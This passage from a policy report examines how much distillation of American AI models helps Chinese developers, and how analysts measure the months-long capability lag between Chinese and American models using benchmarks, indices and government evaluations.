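R1 doesn't show whether Amodei's argument or the efficiency argument is right, because both are consistent with a follower catching up while RL is cheap. The two can be tested once leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on RL. If the leader's compute advantage also grows, the lag should get longer under Amodei's argument, but stay the same or shrink under the efficiency argument.

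If a lack of compute holds followers back, they should keep up best in mathematics, where attempts are short and easy to grade, and fall behind on software and office work, where each attempt takes hours. Followers that make up for scarce chips with better methods should catch up on long tasks too, and with less RL compute than the leader used.

A change in chip supply would be especially informative. If Chinese developers suddenly gained access to many more chips and Amodei is right, their lag should shrink once they have had time to train new models. If they lost access and the lag stayed the same for several generations of models, the efficiency argument would look stronger. But a steady lag could also mean that followers were learning from the leader's models, so a fair test would have to measure how much of their training data came from those models.

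## Distillation of American models by Chinese developers

Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones. Published papers and two American disclosures from 2026 leave little doubt about this. People disagree about how much this distillation helps, and nobody outside the companies has measured its effect on a frontier model. Smaller experiments suggest that it helps a lot at the start of post-training and less afterwards.

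### What a stronger model can supply

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers published in 2015, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible output. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* contrasts this with today's looser meaning, training a weaker model on text that a stronger one has written. Customers of closed models such as Claude don't see the full probabilities, so they can only do the looser kind, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

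The most direct use of this text is supervised fine-tuning. The follower sends the stronger model many requests, throws out the bad replies and trains its own model on the rest. It can reuse the answers to hard questions without paying for them again. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

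Models learn more from written reasoning than from answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on school mathematics problems. It solved 3.4 percent of the test problems after training on only questions and answers, and 52 to 55 percent after training with written reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On harder competition problems the gain was much smaller, from 11 percent to between 12 and 16. The untuned model had solved under 1 percent of the school problems, so part of the large gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer.

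A stronger model can also grade the attempts that a follower's model makes during RL. This is useful for open-ended work, where no program can check the result and the follower would otherwise need human comparisons to train a reward model. The stronger model can also write new RL tasks, which the follower would otherwise have to buy or build.

### What the follower still has to provide

Distillation can't supply the base model. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, makes this point in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Stealing the weights would give a developer the model itself, but distillation only lets it speed up or skip some stages of training.

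The follower also needs its own chips for RL, because its model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Even with plenty of Claude outputs, the follower needs most of the computing power that RL would otherwise take.

Distillation works less well on long tasks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). A small mistake can put the student model in a situation its teacher never encountered, so the teacher's examples don't show how to recover. A model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps and never recovers completes about 90 percent of ten-step tasks but only about 37 percent of hundred-step tasks. Reinforcement learning gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

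A student model that only imitates its teacher is also unlikely to surpass it. But developers can filter the teacher's answers, combine several teachers and add RL, which makes it possible for the student to do better. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks distillation from Opus was a large part of the reason.

### Anthropic's disclosure, converted to tokens

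In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence.

Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens, so the table's token estimates for each company use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column compares these estimates with the roughly 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset.

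| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | 130 to 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |

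Other public datasets are smaller still. OpenThoughts 3, a collection of reasoning examples, has about 10 billion tokens, and Tülu 3, a general set from 2024, has about 500 million, according to the RLHF Book. MiniMax could therefore have kept only one in ten of its exchanges and still had enough for a large fine-tuning dataset.

The totals probably overstate the useful data. Lambert says developers mostly use stronger models to clean up and improve data they already have, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. But the totals leave out undetected use of Anthropic's models and any use of other companies' models.

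DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have helped its models much. If all of them had been used for grading, they would have covered less than 3 percent of the 5.3 million attempts used to train R1-Zero. Lambert thinks a small team was probably running an experiment.

MiniMax is the strongest case. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It evidently thought the new model was worth learning from.

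The data was also cheap. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost $2 million to $5 million, or 1 to 4 percent of the $141 million it disclosed spending on research compute in a year. For $2 million, it could have bought 1,000 to 10,000 tasks from human experts, which typically cost $200 to $2,000 each.

### The September 2026 advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say it shortened development times and cut costs, but don't say by how much.

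If "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" is meant literally, each exchange averaged roughly 1,000 tokens, a tenth or less of Lambert's assumption. At that length, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would total about 13 billion tokens, which is less than Olmo 3's dataset. The agencies may have been speaking loosely, but the estimate of volume depends on the average length of an exchange, which nobody has published.

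Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the list can't explain how the original R1 caught up with o1.

They also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had already doubted this in August in *How distillation is used today*, because Fable 5 had come out too late to be much use as a teacher for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data.

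The evidence about Alibaba is easier to check because it comes from an April 2025 paper by the company's own researchers. AsiaOne reports that they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek ran the most direct comparison of RL and distillation when it developed R1. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL. They fine-tuned another copy, without RL, on the about 800,000 examples they had prepared for R1. They also distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models. The table combines their RL result with the distillation scores in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

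| Model | Training | AIME, % | MATH, % | GPQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek's full method | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 32B | RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 14B | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation beat RL by 26 points on AIME and 7 on the science test GPQA. Even the 7-billion-parameter student did better on AIME than the much larger model trained with RL. Distillation also needed little data, about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each). The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, but a follower that distills another company's model doesn't pay that cost.

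The table also shows that the base model matters. Every student learned from the same teacher, but the smaller ones recovered less of its ability, especially in science. None matched R1, which DeepSeek had trained with RL on a far larger base model.

Later studies mostly agree that distillation works well for small models. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites several that found it cheaper and more effective than RL. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) attributes distillation's effectiveness to its distilled model trying other approaches and commenting on its own progress more often than the base model or models trained with RL alone.

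However, a follower may get similar benefits without a stronger teacher. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of a model. Before RL, one was trained on 16 solutions per question from QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, and the other on 16 solutions per question that the model had generated itself. After RL, the version trained on its own solutions solved more problems with 64 attempts at each, and did as well or better with a single attempt. Its training solutions were more varied, while the distilled version's output tended to be rambling and repetitive.

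The strongest teacher isn't always the best one. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were almost equally accurate, but one had learned to reason more briefly. Using the briefer teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96 to 56.88, probably because its reasoning left out steps the student needed. Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest ones.

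These student models are all much smaller than the models Chinese developers release. The results support using distillation to start reasoning training, but they don't show how much of its benefit remains after months of RL on a frontier model.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it has traffic records that outsiders can't see.

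At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. In September, China's commerce ministry called U.S. accusations groundless and said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

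At least one American developer has also distilled a Chinese model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Thinking Machines could do this legally because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. Whether distillation breaks a contract is a separate question from how much it helps.

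Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner similarly thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that distillation gives reasoning training a very good start but is not the main driver of Chinese progress.

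Lambert adds that the effect of distillation is shrinking. Before developers scaled up RL, fine-tuning produced more of a model's final performance, so good examples from a stronger model mattered more. Developers now have to generate more data, filter it and run extensive RL after fine-tuning. Distillation still helps most when a follower enters a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead.

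In the most explicit estimate, Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a follower reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. That saving would probably not offset the roughly tenfold compute disadvantage it assumes for many Chinese developers. It calls the evidence weak. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation.

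Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits the idea that followers save on experiments by learning from the leader, but Z.ai's doesn't. Overall, the evidence suggests that distillation contributed substantially, especially at MiniMax, but it isn't enough to call distillation the main cause across all six companies.

### What would happen if access were cut off

Losing the compute saving from distillation would add to a follower's lag in the same way as a shortage of chips. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, losing a 1.5-fold saving would eventually add three or four months. Losing a threefold saving, which would count as "several times", would add nine or ten months and more than double the average Chinese lag of seven months. These figures are closer to a worst case, because they assume that the follower finds no substitute and can't buy more compute.

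The effect would take time to appear, because developers would keep the data they had collected and finish the models already in training. After that, if distillation is the main driver, the lag should grow with each new generation of models. It should grow first in fields where American models have only recently become good and nobody else offers a suitable model to distill.

If distillation is one factor among several, the lag should lengthen for a while and then stabilise as developers find replacements for it. They could buy more expert data, learn from open models or train on their own models' best attempts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts this outcome, with a temporary setback that hurts independent developers most. Large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data from their own products.

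ByteDance already offers a partial comparison, because it has reportedly decided not to train on other companies' outputs. If it kept pace with its rivals before a cut-off and pulled ahead afterwards, that would suggest distillation had been helping them. But ByteDance also has more money than the independent companies and has been buying large amounts of data, so a difference could have other causes.

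If distillation were actually cut off at the same time as chip controls were tightened, the two effects would be hard to separate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that acting on both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't say how much of that would come from stopping distillation. The speed of the change would give some indication. Losing access to a teacher model should slow the next round of fine-tuning fairly soon, while a chip shortage would also reduce RL and experiments and would probably widen the gap for longer.

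## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

Telling whether chip controls or a cut-off from American models slow Chinese developers down requires measuring how far behind they are, and estimates vary widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had "reset the AI race overnight". Two months earlier, the US government's testing centre had put the best Chinese model about eight months behind. Most of the disagreement comes from which tests people use and how they convert scores into months.

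### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. Early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it, so it can't compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

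*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50 percent and one at 155 scores 73 percent. Models at 170 and 175 score 98 and 99 percent, so the same 5-point difference in capability barely changes the score.

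Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both tests and their scores indicate how hard each one is. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of software task that a model could complete. At that rate, an 8-point gap would mean tasks about three times as long.

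Scores for existing models change when new results come in. In a version of the index that covered models up to December 2025, Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 152.9. By May 2026, their scores were 146.5 and 150.9. The gap had fallen from 8.3 points to 4.5, though neither model had changed.

Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an important Chinese release from April 2026, is listed without a score in Epoch AI's table from the end of May.

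### From scores to months

To measure the lag, the table matches each of four record-setting Chinese models with the first American model that reached its score. Kimi K3's score is a preliminary one that scaling01 calculated from the first test results, and the other scores come from Epoch AI.

| Chinese record | ECI | First American model to reach it | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | o1, 5 December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.5 months |
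| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai), 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 16 July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 5.3 months |

The lag fell from eight months to five in the 13 days between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, although the Chinese record rose by less than 2 points. GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 scored above it, so the lag was then measured from the next big American step, Gemini 3 Pro, which came out more than three months after GPT-5.

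R1's lag of 1.5 months is also lower than Epoch AI's published minimum of four months. Epoch AI seems to count from the release of the last American record that the Chinese model had matched. For R1 that was o1-mini, released in September 2024 with a score of 136.6, which makes the lag 4.3 months. Either release date is a valid starting point, since R1 scored between the two American models.

Epoch AI repeats its calculation for every day since 2023 and treats scores within 1 point as equal. The resulting gap averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old.

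### From lags to a catch-up rate

The catch-up rate comes from fitting a straight line to the lags:

*lag = starting lag + slope × years since the first observation*

A slope of −2 means the lag shrinks by two months a year, which is a catch-up rate of +2. The four pairs in the table give a slope of +3.2, so the lag appears to grow by about three months a year. But without R1, the remaining three pairs, all from 2026, give a slope of −5.9, so Chinese developers appear to be catching up quickly. The four pairs illustrate the method, but they are far too few to estimate a rate.

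Another way is to fit a line to each side's scores and compare the slopes:

*yearly change in lag, in months = 12 × (1 − follower's points per year ÷ leader's points per year)*

scaling01's fits from July 2026 put Moonshot at 13.8 points a year, Z.ai at 16.2, OpenAI at 14.3 and Anthropic at 18.1. Moonshot's lag behind OpenAI would then grow by 0.4 months a year, and its lag behind Anthropic by 2.9. Z.ai's lag behind OpenAI would shrink by 1.6 months a year. Anthropic's slope rises to 25 if scaling01 includes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations and whose ECI outsiders had to estimate. The choice of companies therefore decides whether the lag appears to grow or shrink.

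### Open models against closed ones

Several groups measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This gap is a reasonable proxy for how far Chinese models trail American ones, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and nearly all leading American ones are closed. It works less well for the period before July 2024, when Meta's Llama models were among the best open models and Chinese models were further behind.

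In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were an average of three months and 7 points behind. For early 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points. The increase is too small to mean much. The earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one over only five months, and the 90 percent interval for the 8-point gap runs from 7 to 11.

Both lags are also surprisingly short for gaps of that size. Epoch AI found that the best models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI allows for the margin of error. It resamples the benchmark scores many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open model as level with the older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. A model that is probably still behind can therefore count as level,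 which is why the stricter count gives six months.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares closed and open models on 17 separate benchmarks, without combining them into an index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had crossed first, and each counted as a lag of 4.3 months. The paper excludes a threshold if the benchmark probably lacked a result for an important model.

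Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. The lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference when it tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and developers had no access to two of them. It ran the model on cloud-based chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly.

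| Test | GPT-5.5, % | Claude Opus 4.6, % | DeepSeek V4 Pro, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025, mock school mathematics exam | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |

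V4 Pro came within 5 points of Opus 4.6 on the first three tests and beat it on one of them. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V4 Pro appeared about level with models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Tuning to public tests would explain this pattern, but so would a real weakness in abstract reasoning and long programming tasks, which the two held-out tests cover. V4 Pro might have done just as badly on public versions of those tests.

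CAISI's scale resembles the ECI but works with individual tasks:

*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(capability − difficulty)))*

CAISI's scale gives equal weight to five fields, which are cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were at least 12 times V4 Pro's. The trend lines CAISI fitted to the American and Chinese records are about eight months apart.

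### Why percentages are misleading

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported around 3 percent. Stanford researchers have put the American lead on a preference leaderboard at 2.7 percent.

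When models score close to the maximum, a small percentage gap in scores can mean a large difference in error rates. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, only about 6 percent below GPT-5.5's 96 percent, but got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

A percentage lead has almost no meaning on a preference leaderboard. People choose between two anonymous answers, and the site converts their choices into ratings like those in chess. Only differences between ratings matter. If the leader had 1,500 points, a lead of 2.7 percent would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers about 56 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model would cut the lead to 1.6 percent, but people would prefer the leader's answers just as often. Converting any of these percentages into months requires a history of scores on the same test.

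### Kimi K3 on different tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was by far the largest open-weight model. American developers had also just released strong models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 37 days old and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was seven days old.

| Test | Who chose or ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 benchmarks | Moonshot | K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12 |
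| Code Arena, web page design | Public votes | K3 first with 1,679, Fable 5 at 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis index | A testing company | K3 third, about 1.5 months behind |
| ECI, preliminary | scaling01, from several sources | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | Epoch AI | K3 about 39%, some American models close to 90% |
| Cyberattack assessment | The British and US governments | K3 32.2%, top American models 76.2% on average |

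The benchmarks Moonshot selected favoured K3's strengths. scaling01 counts 24 of the 35 as vision or agent benchmarks, and none as tests of cyber, long documents or serious mathematics. K3 still lost to Fable 5 more often than it won.

The Decoder reports that the Code Arena result was a first for a Chinese model. But K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means that people would prefer K3's web page about 57 percent of the time, and the result covers only one kind of programming.

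The Artificial Analysis index is broader, but agent work and short coding tasks make up 58 percent of it. scaling01 used the usual relationship between this index and the ECI to predict an ECI of 158.3 for K3. Calculating the ECI directly from the available benchmarks gave 155.5. The 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

On the ECI, scaling01 put K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gives 6.1 months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the lag to be at least four months, with a best guess of six. He thought K3 was closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining. He also pointed out that K3 ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, usually with many more tokens than the American models used on similar tests.

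K3 did worst on the government cyber tests. The scores in the table come from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The assessment itself, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), bases K3's overall cyber rating on only one benchmark with 41 tasks, all about turning software flaws into working attacks, so CAISI gives K3 a wider margin of error than the other models.

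In July, one could reasonably conclude that K3 had caught up at building web pages but was far behind in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The ECI estimate averages over such differences. It is the best single figure for K3's general ability, but a poor predictor of how well the model does on any one kind of work.

### Estimates side by side

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills for longer. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises its results from July 2026, when it had not yet run these tests on K3. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. AISI put recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

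In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of the gap from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The newest measurement, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was about four months to release and five to open weights. Neither model completed the hardest network, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

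| Date | What it compares | Lag in months | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models since 2023 | 3 | Epoch AI, ECI |
| End of 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI, ECI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 | CAISI, tasks in five fields |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models since January | 4, or 6 on a strict match | Epoch AI, ECI |
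| 2026 | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?*, thresholds |
| 2026 | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?*, thresholds |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4 to 5.3, or 6.1 on trend lines | scaling01, preliminary ECI |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI, reported by Clark |
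| September 2026 | Chinese open models and American models | 4 | Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, cyber | About 4 | AISI, simulated networks |

The two longest recent estimates, from CAISI and from the private benchmarks, are also the ones that rely most on tests developers couldn't see.

### What distorts the estimates

Chinese progress is measured in jumps, and between releases the measured lag grows by one day every day. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out in April. If no better Chinese model had followed by 18 May, the lag would have been six months, even with no change in either country's models. An estimate made just after a big Chinese release therefore understates the typical lag, and one made just before a release overstates it.

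The length of a lag is known only once a Chinese model catches up, so an average of completed lags leaves out American records that are still unmatched. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was already eight months old. Kimi K2.5 did so in late January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. An average of completed lags taken in December 2025 would have left out this long one.

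The problem is worst for studies that sort lags by the date of the American model, because they can include a recent American model only if a follower matched it quickly. *How far behind are open models?* sorts lags by the date of the open model instead, so its figures for different years can be compared fairly.

Developers can train on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, and test questions can leak into the training data. Epoch AI cites evidence that developers of open models tune to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

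Other errors can make Chinese models look further behind than they are. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC-AGI questions have also passed through American companies' servers during testing. Such errors could explain part of the longer lag on private benchmarks, though CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and still found a lag of eight months.

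**Unreleased models.** A developer may have a model for weeks before its release date. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, more than 5 points above the score K3 reached in July. Including Mythos Preview would widen the gap in points but wouldn't lengthen K3's measured lag, because K3 scored well below it. scaling01 also suspects that Chinese developers spend less time on safety tests before a release, so release dates could understate the American lead by another month.

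Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 uses 148 daily lags, but few of them are independent. Only a handful of open models set records in that time, so most of the daily values repeat the same comparison with one more day added. The 110 or so observations in *How far behind are open models?* have a similar weakness, because a model like R1 can cross thresholds on many benchmarks at once. Shifting the dates of two or three releases could change the direction of the trend.

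### Convergence on a preference leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) avoids some of these problems by looking at many developers rather than two countries. It analyses ratings from LM Arena, a large preference leaderboard, between March 2024 and September 2026. The full data cover 422 models from 59 organisations. The analysis uses eight categories with continuous records, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

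For each new release, the analysis compared the developer's improvement in a category with how far it had trailed the best rival in that category. After adjusting for the usual differences between developers, categories and periods, each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. A developer that trailed by 50 points in coding and 10 in creative writing would be expected to improve about 19 points more in coding than in creative writing. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test, and it was strongest among weaker models.

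Part of this could be luck, since a model that scores unusually badly in one category will probably do better next time. Raman and colleagues tested for this and found that luck alone didn't explain the pattern.

They also theorize that gaps close because developers want to win comparisons and each further improvement in a skill costs more than the last. A developer that is weak in coding can therefore gain more from a given investment there than a rival that is already strong. If this holds in every category, and developers keep improving where they are behind, the gaps eventually close. The gaps may persist if followers invest much less or are permanently worse at turning investment into ability.

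Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap on LM Arena between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

Moonshot's results over the year fit the theory. K3 was weakest in cyber in July, and in October K3.1 Pro performed as well on cyber networks as a leading American model that was four months old. But the two tests were different, so they don't show how much Moonshot improved.

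The study is weaker evidence about the gap between American and Chinese models, because it groups models by developer and many of the models that moved closer to the leader are American. People also vote for answers they like, and most voters can't judge whether a model could find a new proof or break into a network. Raman and colleagues add that they can't show from their data that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

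### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap clearly shrank between early 2024 and January 2025. On the ECI, it fell from 14 months when a Chinese model passed GPT-4 to about four months when R1 came out, even using the longer of the two estimates for R1. The threshold study also found that the gap was smallest at R1's release.

The gap then grew again during 2025. R1 appeared while RL for reasoning was still cheap and new, and the next American models took longer to match. o3 stayed ahead of every Chinese model for more than nine months, and GLM-5.1 came close to GPT-5 eight months after GPT-5's release.

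The evidence for 2026 is mixed. K2.6 and K3 were both about five months behind on the ECI, a shorter lag than GLM-5.1's. AISI's repeated measurements of cyber skills showed a shorter lag in July than in 2025 and little change by December. But scaling01's ECI trend lines never meet, while the same analysis of the Artificial Analysis index projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027. On the private benchmarks, the lag was still growing in the spring.

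Chinese models have probably trailed American ones by a roughly steady five to eight months in general ability since late 2025, though the lag may have shortened somewhat since April 2026. It is much more certain that Chinese models are still behind than that the lag is changing. The data are consistent with a constant lag, but also with one that is shrinking or growing by a few months a year.

The gap in capability can also change while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in April 2024, so five months now bring almost as much progress as ten did before. When K3 came out, it was about 4.5 points behind Fable 5, compared with an average of 8 points for open models earlier in the year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after K3.

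In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-developing chips and the crackdown on distillation. That would be slightly longer than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a single nine-month measurement would not show that the restrictions had worked.

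## The American compute advantage and the leads forecast from it

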